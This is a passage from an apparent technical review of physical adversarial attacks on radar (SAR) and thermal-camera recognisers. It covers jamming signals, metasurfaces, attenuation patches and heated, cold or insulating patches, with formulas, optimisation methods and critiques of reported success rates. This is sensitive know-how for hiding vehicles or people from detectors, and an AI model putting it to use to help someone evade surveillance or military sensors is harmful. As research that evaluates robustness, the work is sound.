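The echo of the reflector itself is the best-supported part of the simulation. SAIPAS builds on a method for calculating trihedral echoes that Polycarpou, Balanis and Birtcher published in 1995 and whose predictions agreed closely with measurements. The simulation has not been tested with several reflectors on or next to a vehicle. A ground-based radar and a turntable could test this more cheaply than an aircraft, by measuring the vehicle and the reflectors separately and then together. The difference between the combined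 image and the sum of the separate ones would show how much the simulation leaves out.

A flight test would need to image the vehicle from the same directions under three conditions: bare, with the reflectors in their optimised arrangement, and with the same reflectors aimed equally well but in other positions. Without the third condition, the test could not rule out that the classifier mislabelled the vehicle only because it had never seen one with bright corner reflectors attached.

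## Jamming and surfaces that alter the radar echo

A corner reflector can only add a bright point to a radar image. An attacker who transmits a signal can also blur an object, place false objects elsewhere in the image or, in principle, dim a real one. A metasurface, a flat panel of small elements whose reflection can be switched electronically, can produce some of the same effects without transmitting. Some researchers have built such hardware and recorded its effect on radar images, and others have calculated signals that make a recogniser fail, but none of the SAR studies below did both.

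### How a signal changes the image

The processing that turns echoes into a complex image is linear, so the image under attack is a sum:

I(s + j) = I(s) + I(j)

Here s is the echo from the scene, j is the attacker's signal and I is the image formation. The attacker controls only j.

In the MSTAR-like radar described earlier, the processor compresses any copy of the chirp, including a false one, into a peak about 3,000 times shorter than the pulse. A signal that doesn't match the chirp stays faint and spread out in range, so the attacker needs far more power to brighten any single pixel. This is why a jammer has to know or record the waveform.

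Timing sets the false object's position in range. Its position across the line of sight depends on how the phase changes from pulse to pulse. If the attacker's transmitter is off by a constant frequency Δf, the false object moves along the track by

Δx = λrΔf / 2v

where λ is the wavelength, r the range and v the aircraft's speed. At 4,500 metres and 50 m/s, an error of 1 hertz moves the object by 1.4 metres, or nearly five pixels, although 1 hertz is only about a ten-billionth of the radar's frequency. Random phase errors smear the object along the track instead.

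Dimming a target is harder than adding a false one, because the attacker's signal has to arrive in opposite phase to the target's echo. If a pixel has amplitude 1 and the attacker adds amplitude a with a phase error φ, the result is

√(1 + a² − 2a cos φ)

With a = 0.5 and no phase error, the amplitude falls to 0.5. With a phase error of 60 degrees, or about 5 millimetres of path length, it falls only to 0.87. If the phase is random, the pixel's average power rises by a quarter, so a jammer without precise phase control makes the target brighter on average.

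A metasurface avoids part of this problem because it reflects the radar's own pulse, which already has the right chirp. *A Broadband Information Metasurface-Assisted Target Jamming System for Synthetic Aperture Radar* (2024) analyzes how switching the surface's state affects the image. If the surface changes state N times during a pulse, each slice of the pulse contains only about 1/N of the bandwidth and produces a peak N times as wide. The slices also no longer add up in phase, so the image blurs in range. State changes between pulses blur it along the radar's track.

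Regular switching produces copies instead of a blur. It adds frequencies above and below the original by the switching frequency f_s. In a chirp, a shift in frequency looks like a delay, so copies appear on either side of the surface at a distance of

ΔR = c·f_s / 2K

where K is the rate at which the chirp's frequency rises. The paper describes its system as effective against any airborne or satellite SAR, without the detailed knowledge of the radar that other jammers need. That is plausible for blurring. An attacker who wants a copy in a particular place still has to know K, because the same switching moves the copy twice as far if the radar's frequency rises half as fast.

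A signal calculated to fool a neural network is more delicate still, because its effect may depend on exact alignment with the input. Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, studied this with networks that identify types of jamming from the raw radar signal. These networks do not classify SAR targets, but clock drift, phase rotation and noise affect both kinds of signal. The researchers searched for a perturbation δ that maximises the average loss over such distortions:

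E[L(f(T(x + δ)), y)]

T is a random combination of time shift, phase rotation and noise. In simulation, their method raised the average success rate by about 10% over the best earlier method when the attacker did not have the target network's weights. Averaging makes the signal more tolerant only of the kinds and sizes of error included in T.

### The attenuation patch

Most attacks on SAR recognisers target classifiers. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, instead attacked a ship detector. Their adversarial attenuation patch (AAP) is a pattern that software subtracts from the pixel values in a rectangle:

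x′ = x − δM

Here δ is the pattern, and M is 1 inside the rectangle and 0 outside. The software takes the rectangle's position and size from the labels that mark the true ships. It revises the pattern 3,000 times, using the sign of the gradient of the detector's loss. After each revision, it sets the pattern's mean to a fixed fraction of the average brightness in the rectangle and trims extreme values so the ship doesn't become an obvious dark square.

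The researchers compared AAP with three older patches on 100 radar images from a public ship dataset. The detector was YOLOv5-M, and the attacker had its weights. The last column gives mean average precision, a combined score for misses and false alarms, with the same half-overlap rule for a correct box as in the car-sticker tests.

| Attack | Ships missed | False alarms per image | Mean average precision |
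|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 0.04 | 97.9% |
| DPatch | 6.5% | 0.05 | 90.4% |
| RobustDPatch | 8.7% | 0.14 | 92.2% |
| AdvPatch | 30.4% | 0.67 | 64.0% |
| AAP | 41.3% | 1.02 | 37.2% |

If the ships that the detector missed before the attack stayed missed, AAP hid about 39% of the ships the detector could otherwise find. The fall in average precision looks larger because it also reflects false alarms, which rose to about one per image. False alarms don't hide ships, though they may help an attacker who wants to confuse an analyst.

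The comparison favours AAP, since the researchers put the older patches at random positions and AAP on the labelled ships. They also didn't test a plain patch that dims the ship evenly by the same amount, so the results don't show how much of the effect comes from the optimised pattern rather than the dimming. The altered images also degraded five other detectors, but all five belong to the same YOLO family.

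Zhang, Qin and Wang give an equation in which a jamming signal combines with the radar echo before image formation, but they did not calculate such a signal or form an image from it. They got all their results by subtracting pixel values.

AAP's pixel changes would be hard to reproduce with a real radar signal, because subtracting brightness from a ship means cancelling part of its echo, pixel by pixel, with the phase accuracy described above. A ship at sea can easily move by more than 5 millimetres while the radar forms the image. Barrage jamming, which inspired AAP, floods the radar with noise. This noise has no fixed phase relation to the echo, so on average it adds brightness, while AAP removes it.

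### Attacks through a simulated radar

Lemeire and colleagues describe two earlier attacks that did include the radar's processing, at least in simulation. One, SAR-PeGA, which Xia, Liu and Li published in 2023, starts from a universal perturbation calculated on image pixels. It then searches for the sequence of phase changes whose echo, after image formation, comes closest to that pattern. Even a close match in pixels may fool the classifier less often than the original pattern, because the echo may not reproduce the features that caused the misclassification.

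MIGAA (Xie, Peng and colleagues, 2024) places switched surfaces around the target and searches for the switching that raises the classifier's loss, so it doesn't need to reproduce a pixel pattern. Like the other early physical attacks, MIGAA and the attack described above assume that the attacker knows the radar's viewing direction. Both were tested only in simulation.

In *An Active Jammer-Based Adversarial Attack Method Against SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues used a transmitter instead of a surface. Their software starts with a recorded echo, or calculates one from a stored image, and adds the jammer's signal. It then forms a new image, runs the classifier on it, and revises the signal until the label changes. On MSTAR, the attack's success rate averaged about 90% across six networks, ranging from 71.3% for the Swin Transformer to 99.4% for a small convolutional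 network. Signals designed on one network fooled another at most 75.6% of the time.

These rates assume a very well-informed attacker, because the software needs the radar's imaging parameters and the classifier's output for the exact image under attack. The 90% is therefore an estimate of what a jammer could achieve with that output known in advance.

The three attacks above try to change the label of a real vehicle. In *SATEN*, Doom, Szul and Borth (2023) instead created virtual targets where there was no vehicle. They added the radar returns expected from a vehicle to those from an empty background, taking phase into account. The vehicles came from a second version of the SAMPLE dataset.

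Classifiers trained on real targets did not accurately classify the virtual ones, which is a poor result for an attacker who wants a decoy to pass as a particular vehicle. One reason may be that an added echo casts no shadow.

The virtual targets were also detectable. A model trained only on real data separated real from spoofed images with over 95% accuracy, using its own confidence values and the known proportion of spoofed images. An operator would not know that proportion, and a low one would lead to many false alarms. If one image in 1,000 is spoofed and the check is right 95% of the time on both kinds, it raises about 50 false alarms for every spoofed image it catches. A network trained on both kinds of image told them apart with over 99.9% accuracy and identified the vehicle with over 99.5%. That result applies to the kind of spoofing the network was trained on, and an attacker may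 use another.

### What hardware has done

The metasurface jamming system from 2024 was tested against an airborne SAR with 0.15-metre resolution. The aircraft flew past a parked car with the panel on the car's roof. The car stood out clearly from the low vegetation around it when the panel was off. Turning the panel on blurred the car's image, and the 2024 paper reports a similarity of 87.2% between the car and the vegetation. Switching the panel on and off at regular intervals produced two false images.

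The false images were copies of only the panel, which has an area of 0.18 m², about 2% of the car's area seen from above. According to the paper, the surface should produce copies of the whole car only if it covers the whole body. The paper's other demonstration, which hides and duplicates an airliner at Beijing's airport, is a simulation based on a satellite image.

The signal model also assumes that switching reverses the phase, but the paper describes the elements as shifting it by a quarter of a cycle. An element that spends equal time in two such states leaves half of the reflected power unmodulated, so a good part of the echo would stay at the true position.

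The paper repeatedly concludes that the system would mislead recognition software, but it doesn't report any recogniser's output for its images. It therefore describes a flight test of SAR jamming and doesn't fill the gap that Lemeire and colleagues point out in flight tests of attacks on recognition.

Two other projects measured metasurfaces. In *Time-Modulated Metasurface-Assisted Moving Target Jamming for Synthetic Aperture Radar*, Ding, Mu and colleagues (2025) built a surface, measured its reflection and used it in experiments with a radar mode that detects moving objects on the ground. The radar's output showed several false moving targets, with different spacings and strengths, but the experiments did not involve a network that classifies or detects vehicles by their appearance.

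*Programmable Electromagnetic Space via Metasurface Clusters* (2026) reports that, in an anechoic chamber (a room whose walls absorb radio waves), groups of metasurfaces closely reproduced the scattering patterns of three reference objects under three directions of illumination, though the peaks shifted slightly in direction. A scattering pattern gives the total strength of the echo in each direction. A SAR image also shows where on the object the echo comes from, so two objects with the same pattern can still look different to a recogniser.

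### Near-field millimetre-wave imaging

The most detailed work on calculated signals and measured data concerns scanners like those used to check airport passengers. In *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks*, Dorje, Madden and colleagues (2026) moved a small radar across a 25 by 25 centimetre square, with the target 23 centimetres away. Software combined readings from 31,250 positions on the same principle as a SAR. A second radar beside the target acted as the attacker.

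To isolate the attacker's signal, the researchers recorded the scene with and without it, aligned the two recordings and subtracted one from the other. They often needed many attempts to get a usable signal, because the two radars had to be closely synchronized in time and frequency. The recordings show a false echo at a distance where there was no object. The researchers collected over 312,500 clean waveforms and about 40,000 attack waveforms.

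The attacks on the images were simulations that used these recordings. For each scanner position, software chose the strength and phase of the attacker's signal to make the final image look blank or like a different object. The attacker knew the scanner's positions, timing and waveform, and the echo it received. Dorje and colleagues argue that this is realistic for an airport scanner because an attacker could install an identical one, but an attacker can't rehearse an aircraft's pass over a vehicle in that way.

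The researchers tested ten methods of forming the image, five classical and five based on neural networks. With no limit on power, hiding the object took an average of 0.23 times the scanner's signal power against the classical methods and 4.6 times against the neural ones. When the attacker was limited to a tenth of the scanner's power, images from back-projection, a standard classical method, had a structural similarity of 0.97 to the blank image. Images from one of the neural methods had a similarity of only 0.05 and still resembled the real object.

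This suggests that neural image formation is harder to attack, but the comparison is uneven. Three of the five neural methods could handle only simulated data, and the researchers trained the other two on simulated data as well. They measured how far an attacker could change an image but did not run a recogniser on any of the images. A person or a program might still detect that something was wrong with an altered image.

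The researchers could not run the full attack in hardware. Their low-cost radars do not support the synchronisation it requires, and scanning one image can take hours.

### Hardware and recogniser in one experiment

Outside SAR, Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026) tested a working metasurface against a trained classifier in *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*. They attacked systems that use Wi-Fi signals to detect what people in a room are doing. They trained a neural network to learn how each setting of the metasurface changes the received signal, then used software to search for a sequence of settings that reproduces the recording of a real activity.

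In one version, the attacker had no access to the victim's receiver and used an eavesdropping antenna in a symmetrical position. A classifier trained only on genuine recordings assigned 58% of the resulting fakes to the intended activity, compared with 20% by chance. This is good evidence that a calculated pattern can control a classifier's output even on real hardware. But the transmitter and receiver stood still, no genuine activity disturbed the room, and the attacker could calibrate the surface beforehand. An attacker facing a SAR may get only a single pass from an unknown direction.

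| Work | Measured with hardware | How the attacked image or signal arose | Recogniser tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAP | Nothing | Subtraction of pixels | Yes, ship detectors |
| SAR-PeGA and MIGAA | Nothing | Simulated echo and image formation | Yes, classifiers |
| Active jammer | Nothing | Simulated echo and image formation | Yes, classifiers |
| SATEN | No jamming hardware | Returns added in data | Yes, classifiers |
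| Panel on a car | Echo and SAR image in flight | Real jamming | No |
| False moving targets | Surface and radar experiments | Real jamming | No, only movement detection |
| Metasurface clusters | Scattering patterns | No SAR image | No |
| Near-field imaging | Clean and attack waveforms | Simulated from the recordings | No |
| Wi-Fi sensing | Surface and received signal | Real manipulation | Yes, activity classifier |

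For SAR, simulations have shown that a jamming signal can make a classifier err, and a flight has shown that a working surface can change the image. No experiment has yet shown that such a surface can make a recogniser err. A first test could take little work, because the flight over the car already produced images with the panel on and off. Running a detector on both sets would show whether the blurring hides the car or only makes it look strange. The test would also need images of the bare car from the same directions, since even a panel that is switched off changes the echo from the roof.

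## Hot, cold and insulating patches against thermal cameras

To fool a thermal camera, an attacker has to change the radiation that leaves the target. That radiation depends on the surface's temperature, its emissivity and the temperature of its surroundings. Attackers rarely control the surroundings, but they can heat or cool the surface, insulate it from the warm body underneath, or cover it with a material of different emissivity. Researchers have tried all of these methods with real cameras, mostly on pedestrians less than 15 metres away.

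### Heating and cooling

A heated patch constantly loses heat to the air. Keeping an area A at temperature T in air at temperature T_air takes a power of

P = hA(T − T_air)

where h is the rate of heat loss, about 10 W/m²K in still air. A pattern covering 3 m² of a vehicle's side would need about 300 watts to stay 10 °C warmer than the air. A wind of 5 m/s roughly triples h, so the same 300 watts would then keep the pattern only about 3 °C warmer.

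Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, attached light bulbs to a 35-centimetre square of cardboard that a person held in front of the body. They believed this was the first physical attack on a thermal pedestrian detector. The bulbs drew at most 22 watts in total, enough to warm the board by about 9 °C on average in still air if the heat left through both sides.

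Heat also spreads sideways and blurs the pattern. The temperature around a single bulb fell off smoothly in a bell curve. The blurring is worse on metal, because in an hour heat travels roughly 20 centimetres through steel, compared with roughly 2 centimetres through cloth. A fine pattern of hot and cold fixed directly to a steel hull would therefore merge into one warm area. Chen and colleagues name heat spreading, heat loss to moving air and rapid battery drain as the weaknesses of heated designs.

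Chemical pastes and gels need no battery, but they last only a matter of hours. *HOTCOLD Block* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used a warming paste that averaged 53 °C for six hours and a cooling paste that reached 24 °C and lasted four hours. The cold patches of Hu and colleagues (2026) stayed at about 24 °C for up to ten hours. A patch at 24 °C looks cold only against something warmer. It is 8 degrees colder than clothing at 32 °C, but the outside of a coat in winter may be at 8 °C, and the patch would be the brightest thing on it if it still held 24 °C.

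### Insulation

An insulating patch slows the flow of heat from the body to the outer surface. If the surface underneath stays at T_b and the air and surroundings are both at T_s, the outer surface settles at

T_out = T_s + (T_b − T_s) / (1 + hR)

The patch's thermal resistance, R, is its thickness divided by its conductivity. For 5 millimetres of aerogel, a very light and porous solid, R is about 0.25 m²K/W. On a body at 32 °C in surroundings at 18 °C, the outside of the patch settles at 22 °C, 10 degrees below the bare surface next to it.

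Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Infrared Invisible Clothing*, compared two fabrics, two insulating tapes and aerogel, and chose aerogel because it insulated well and its performance stayed stable over time. A patch still starts at its storage temperature and takes a few minutes to settle, so a short trial with a patch straight from a cold room would overstate its effectiveness.

Sunlight can reverse the effect because an insulated surface can't pass the heat it absorbs to the body behind it. The aerogel in the example warms by nearly 30 °C if it absorbs 400 watts of sunlight per square metre in still air. Thick armour warms much more slowly, so a patch that looks cold on a vehicle at night may look hot at noon.

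### Changing emissivity

A low-emissivity covering needs no power, and its edges stay sharp because the pattern does not depend on temperature differences within the surface. The aluminium film that Zhu and colleagues stuck on cars was 0.08 millimetres thick. Chen and colleagues built an array of panels whose emissivity changes by 0.32 under an applied voltage.

If the emissivity of a surface at 32 °C falls from 0.90 to 0.58 in surroundings at 18 °C, the surface emits 157 W/m² less but reflects 130 W/m² more. The total radiation leaving it therefore falls only from 483 to 456 W/m², and its apparent temperature only from 30.7 to 26.4 °C.

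Chen and colleagues measured a difference of 2–3 °C on their own device. In the linear approximation the difference is 0.32 × (T − T_s), so their reading would fit a surface 6 to 9 °C warmer than its surroundings. That is plausible for panels worn over clothing, and blurring between neighbouring panels would lower the reading further.

If the surroundings are as warm as the surface, T_s equals T and the formula becomes

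W = εσT⁴ + (1 − ε)σT⁴ = σT⁴

When the surroundings are at the same temperature as the surface, the emissivity cancels out. A low-emissivity patch emits less radiation but reflects more by the same amount, so it disappears from the image. In warmer surroundings, the patch looks hotter than the surface around it. The table repeats the calculation for a surface at 32 °C.

| Surroundings | Emissivity 0.90 | Emissivity 0.58 | Change |
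|---|---|---|---|
| −20 °C | 27.9 °C | 13.5 °C | −14.4 °C |
| 18 °C | 30.7 °C | 26.4 °C | −4.3 °C |
| 32 °C | 32.0 °C | 32.0 °C | 0 |
| 46 °C | 33.5 °C | 38.1 °C | +4.6 °C |

A clear sky can easily have an apparent temperature of −20 °C, and sunlit ground can have one of 46 °C. The same foil can therefore look very cold on a vehicle's roof, where it reflects the sky, and warm on the vehicle's lower side, where it reflects the ground. Aluminium foil also oxidises easily, and dirt or a film of water raises its emissivity.

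*MEC-Patch* (Huang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) simulates patches for visible and thermal cameras but leaves out reflection, on the grounds that emission dominates when the object is warmer than its surroundings. Emission makes up most of the total, but an attack depends on the difference between two materials, and in the example above reflection cancels 83% of that difference. Counting emission alone, the apparent temperature would drop by 31 °C instead of 4 °C. Unless the conversion to grey levels corrects for this, the simulated patches have far more contrast than real ones would.

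The table shows that the contrast can vanish or change sign when the ambient temperature changes. This contradicts another claim by Huang and colleagues, that such a change scales the whole pattern evenly and so preserves it. Their argument against temperature-based patches is stronger, because the appearance of those patches depends on wind, sunlight and the state of the target.

### Why shape and position matter

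A thermal image has one grey channel, and a single material usually appears in it as a single grey level. Zhu and colleagues (2021) first calculated a patch in which each pixel could take any grey level. It worked better in simulation than their later bulb pattern, but they abandoned it because they saw no practical way to reproduce so many small temperature differences.

What remains is the choice of where to put the material. If M is a mask that equals 1 under the patch and 0 elsewhere, and c is the patch's grey level, the altered image is

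x′ = x(1 − M) + cM

The material fixes c, so the attacker can change only M. Detectors seem to use the continuous warm shape of a body, which cold areas break up. Hu and colleagues (2026) mapped where YOLOv3 responded in an image and found that its response to the torso became weak and diffuse with the patch present. This fits the explanation, though such maps are only a rough guide to why a network produces a particular output.

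Wei, Yu and Huang (2023), in *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, tested a patch's shape and position separately in simulated attacks on YOLOv3. The optimised shape in its optimised position succeeded 93.6% of the time. The same shape in random positions succeeded 59.7% of the time. Ordinary shapes such as squares and triangles, placed in the best position, succeeded 54.2% of the time.

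The paper also reports 0% when neither shape nor position was optimised. That figure may describe images with no patch, because the paper explains how the team varied shape and position one at a time, but not how it varied both together. Other studies found that randomly placed patches have some effect.

The material still has to contrast with the body. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Infrared Blocks*, varied the grey level of simulated rectangular blocks. Nearly black blocks succeeded 73.9% of the time, compared with 28.1% for blocks close to the pedestrians' grey.

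### How software chooses the layout

An attacker with access to the detector's weights can use gradients to optimise a pattern if its adjustable quantities change smoothly, as the positions of bulbs do. Zhu and colleagues (2021) modelled each bulb as a bell-shaped bright spot of fixed height and width and adjusted only its two coordinates. The final pattern had 22 spots. Their software minimised the detector's highest score for a person, averaged over many people and over random rotations, shifts, noise and changes in brightness.

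Insulation is harder to optimize with gradients, because each piece of cloth either has it or does not. Zhu and colleagues (2022) divided a basic pattern into 20 by 20 squares and gave each square a probability of being insulated. Their software adds random noise to these probabilities and uses a smooth function to push the results close to 0 or 1, which preserves the gradient, then rounds every value at the end. During the search, it also repeats the pattern across a large sheet, cuts out random pieces and bends them, because cloth folds and a camera captures only part of a garment.

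Wei, Yu and Huang let every pixel on the target take a value between 0 and 1 and minimised

highest score + λ₁ × (size and in-between values) − λ₂ × (clustering)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two terms count. With the first term alone, the attack succeeded on every simulated image, but the mask was a scatter of grey dots that nobody could cut from a sheet. Adding the second term made the dots black or white and lowered the success rate to 99.6%. Adding the clustering term pulled them together into one solid shape that someone could make, and lowered the success rate to 93.6%.

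An attacker who sees only the detector's scores can search without a gradient. *HOTCOLD Block* and Hu and colleagues (2026) both used particle swarm optimisation, in which each particle is a complete layout θ that moves with a velocity v:

v ← ωv + a(own best − θ) + b(swarm best − θ), then θ ← θ + v

Each particle is a candidate layout that moves partly in its previous direction, partly towards the best layout it has found so far and partly towards the best that any particle has found. The weights ω, a and b set the balance between these three. Hu, Yao and colleagues instead used differential evolution to choose the position, length, angle and grey level of each block. Their search needed an average of 473 queries for YOLOv3 and 724 for the transformer DETR.

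The choice of search algorithm seems to matter little. In simulations by Hu and colleagues (2026), particle swarm optimisation reached 62.4%, differential evolution 61.8% and a random search 55.4%. The random search still kept the best of many layouts, so its score doesn't show what a patch placed without any search would achieve.

### The trials

The table lists the main real-camera result of each design. The early studies report average precision, which combines the share of people found with the share of boxes that are correct, over a range of thresholds. A 34% fall in average precision therefore does not mean the detector missed 34% of the people.

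| Design | Detector | Threshold | Distance | Size of trial | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulb board, 2021 | YOLOv3 | Does not apply | 3–15 m | 1,853 frames per condition | Average precision down 34.5% |
| Insulating clothing, 2022 | YOLOv3 | 0.7 for success rates | 3, 5 and 7 m | 5 people, 900 frames per condition | Average precision down 64.6% |
| Warming and cooling pastes, 2022 | YOLOv5 | Not given | Up to 4 m | 112 images | Over 90% at 1 and 2 m, about 34% farther away |
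| Learned shape on a person, 2023 | YOLOv3 | 0.5 | 4 and 6 m | About 200 frames per condition | 76.7% to 94.7% |
| Learned shape on a vehicle, 2023 | Rotated Cascade R-CNN | Not given | Several | 750 frames | 92.8% |
| Infrared blocks, 2023 | YOLOv3 | Not given | 3.8–8.6 m | Not given | 40.8% to 100% |
| Universal cold patch (UPPA), 2026 | YOLOv3 | 0.5 | 4.8–8.4 m | 232 images | 92.6% |

The frame counts make some of these trials look larger than they were. At 30 frames a second, the 1,853 frames of the bulb trial are about a minute of video. Each condition in the learned-shape trial consisted of one 20-second recording of a person who moved by no more than 5 degrees. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so 200 of them are much weaker evidence than 200 separate encounters.

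Later designs mostly changed the geometry. *Multi-View Black-Box Physical Attacks on Infrared Pedestrian Detectors Using Adversarial Infrared Grid* (2024) arranges the patches in a grid and describes another attack that needed only two curved strips. *Adversarial Infrared Geometry* (2024) mentions another design that returned to electrically heated patches. UPPA uses blocks with curved edges. Its main novelty is that one layout must work on everyone, whereas the earlier paste and block attacks calculated a new layout for each image.

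### How much the layout adds

Any object held in front of a person hides part of the body. In the bulb trial, volunteers walked the same path with the bulb board, with a blank board and with no board. The blank board lowered average precision by 14.9% and the bulb board lowered it by 34.5%, so the bulbs account for roughly 20 points of the fall.

The clothing trial has the most informative controls, because the same five volunteers turned on the spot in four kinds of clothing. The optimised pattern lowered average precision by 64.6%, a random pattern of squares by 28.3%, a fully insulated garment by 22.8% and ordinary clothes by 4.0%. The fully insulated garment covered the most heat but had the least effect of the three insulating designs, so arranging warm and cold areas in a particular way was more effective than simply hiding heat.

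For the pastes, the comparison with random placement comes only from simulation. Wei, Wang and colleagues varied the number of patches and the size of the square each had to fit inside, measured as a share of the person's height. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Simulated patches | Optimised | Random, no overlap | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 patches, 12% of height | 40.4 | 23.9 | 17.8 |
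| 5 patches, 14% of height | 68.8 | 69.4 | 36.1 |
| 7 patches, 16% of height | 89.9 | 88.4 | 64.6 |

With four small patches, the search clearly helped. In the other two arrangements in the table, it did about as well as placing the patches at random without overlap, which suggests that the high success rate came mostly from covering so much of the body. The search did help in some other large arrangements. With six patches at 14% of height, the optimised layout reached 82.2%, against 67.3% for the random layout without overlap. Hu, Yao and colleagues found only a small gain for their standard arrangement of seven blocks, which succeeded 49.2% of the time in simulation, against 44.6% for random blocks.

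These results affect how to interpret the 93% success rate that the blocks reached in real trials from the front, and UPPA's 92.6%. Neither trial tested the same number of cold patches in random positions, so much of the success could come from wearing several cold objects on the chest rather than from their exact positions.

### Distance, angle and threshold

Wei, Yu and Huang's figure of more than 90% for pedestrians applies to a person standing indoors, 4 metres from the camera and facing within about 10 degrees of it. The rate fell to 83.4% at 30 degrees, 77.3% at 6 metres and 76.7% when the person sat down. It was 87.7% outdoors and averaged 86% over all seven conditions.

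Their vehicle result comes from a single video in which the detector missed the patched vehicle in 696 of 750 frames. They also show images with a second, unpatched vehicle that the detector did find. This control rules out that the detector was failing on everything in the scene, but not that the patched vehicle was hard to detect even without the patch. Swapping the patch between the two vehicles would have tested that.

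Clothing worked from more directions than a single patch did. Zhu and colleagues (2022) measured the clothing's success rate at 5 metres from 11 directions, using 100 frames for each. The rate was highest from the front and back and lowest from the side, where less of the pattern is visible. From the front, it stayed above 80% between 3 and 7 metres and fell quickly beyond that.

The pastes lost most of their effect within 4 metres, but the camera recorded only 160 × 120 pixels, compared with 640 × 480 in the clothing trial. The number of pixels on the patch is a better guide to its effect than the distance in metres.

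UPPA's success rate was 100% up to 6 metres and 85.3% at 8.4 metres. The rates at the seven distances average about 95%, weighted by number of images or not, so the overall 92.6% must come from some other calculation. Some rates also don't fit the stated numbers of images. At 7.2 metres, for example, the paper lists 37 images and a rate of 96.55%, which is impossible with 37 images but matches 28 out of 29. The rates may leave out images in which the detector would have missed the person without the attack. If the rate at 8.4 metres is 29 out of 34, its 95% confidence interval is about 70% to 94%, even if the images are all independent.

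Viewed from the front, the infrared blocks had a success rate of 100% at 3.8 metres, 80.6% at 5.4, 91.2% at 7.0 and 100% at 8.6. The lowest rate, 40.8%, came at 5.4 metres and an angle of 120 degrees. Resolution alone can't explain this pattern, so something else probably varied between the recordings, such as posture, background or the temperature of the pastes.

The same trial shows how much the success rate can depend on the detector's confidence threshold. At 8.6 metres and 120 degrees, Hu, Yao and colleagues report a success rate of 86.4% and an average precision of 100%. Average precision could not be perfect if the detector had lost the person in most frames. One explanation is that it still drew a correct box in every frame, often with a score below the threshold but always above that of any false alarm. In that case, an operator who lowered the threshold enough would have seen the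 person every time.

### Real patches that beat their simulations

Attacks are usually weaker in real conditions than in simulation. The bulb pattern lowered average precision by 64.1% in simulation and 34.5% in front of a camera, and the clothing lowered it by 87.7% and 64.6%. The newer paste designs, however, were more effective in real conditions. The infrared blocks scored 49.2% in simulation and 93% in the frontal trials, and UPPA scored 62.4% and 92.6%.

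Part of the reason may be that the simulations were harder, since they used street scenes with many different people, whereas a trial has a few volunteers at short range. Several patches on a real chest may also cover more of the body than the simulated ones did.

The detectors were also trained on images from one model of car-mounted camera, while the trials used other cameras. A detector may give people lower scores in unfamiliar images, so a slight disturbance could push those scores below the detection threshold. Scores for the same people at the same distances without patches would show how much of the effect comes from the change of camera.

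Testing a fixed layout on new images gives a more cautious estimate of how well it generalises. Hu and colleagues (2026) designed a UPPA patch on one set of thermal images and pasted it unchanged into four other sets. Its success rate against YOLOv3 ranged from 34.3% to 77.0% and was lowest on the set with the most varied weather.

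## Reading a thermal field trial

Two papers from 2026 report success rates above 90% against thermal detectors in tests with a real camera. In one trial, a person carried a cold patch with a calculated outline, called a Fourier shape, and the detector YOLOv3 missed that person 100% of the time at 35 to 45 metres. That rate falls to 10% at a lower confidence threshold. The other paper tested AdvDyn, a patch meant to change its pattern to suit the background. Its headline success rate is 91.55%, but that figure doesn't appear in any of the paper's results tables.

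### How Fourier shapes work

Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, describe the outline of a single patch with one formula:

F(t) = Σ cₖ e^(ikt), with k running from −K to K

As t goes from 0 to 2π, F(t) traces a closed curve in the complex plane, with the real part of F(t) as the horizontal coordinate and the imaginary part as the vertical. The coefficient c₀ sets the centre, c₁ and c₋₁ together form an ellipse, and the higher terms add bumps and notches. In most of the tests K is 6, so 13 complex numbers define the outline.

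The software needs a smooth link between these numbers and the image, or it can't use the detector's gradient. For each pixel it calculates the winding number, which counts how often the curve goes round that point. The result is 1 inside a simple closed curve and 0 outside, which gives the mask of the patch. The software then adjusts the coefficients to minimise

−Σ log(1 − sᵢ) + α × (patch area) + β × (excess fine detail)

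Here sᵢ are the detector's scores for all the boxes it proposes on the person, and α and β weight the other two terms. The first term pushes every score down because a second box could otherwise replace the best one. The finished patches covered an average of about 12% of the box around the person.

### One attack at two thresholds

Yong and colleagues tested their own attack and three earlier ones at a range of confidence thresholds, using about 120 thermal images of pedestrians whom YOLOv3 had detected with very high confidence. One of the earlier attacks, from *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023), was a patch designed to fool a daylight and a thermal camera at once. It succeeded about 95% of the time at a threshold of 0.8 and about 10% of the time at 0.6, so in about 85% of the images it had only lowered the person's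 score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Yong and colleagues blame an inefficient search, but the stopping rule probably matters too. The search by Wei and colleagues ends once the scores fall below a preset threshold, which was 0.7 in their own field trial. With that threshold, the search would stop at a score of 0.69 without trying to lower it to 0.3. The Fourier search continued until the score stayed below 0.1. The comparison therefore shows how fragile the published version of the older attack is, but not how low its scores would go with a stricter threshold.

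For the real trial, Yong and colleagues made a patch from foil-covered insulation and filmed a person carrying it from 45 to 15 metres away. The table gives success rates.

| Distance | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–45 m | 100% | 92% | 10% |
| 25–35 m | 88% | 60% | 11% |
| 15–25 m | 31% | 16% | 4% |

The Fourier patch's effectiveness drops sharply, as the older patch's does, but at lower thresholds. In the farthest distance band, the detector still gave the person a score between 0.1 and 0.5 about 90% of the time.

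### What a lower threshold costs

The defender can choose the threshold after the attacker has made the patch, and can change it during a mission. A lower threshold brings back weak detections of real people, but also of warm rocks, animals and noise. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, a 2026 trial of insulated coats, uses 0.7 for this reason.

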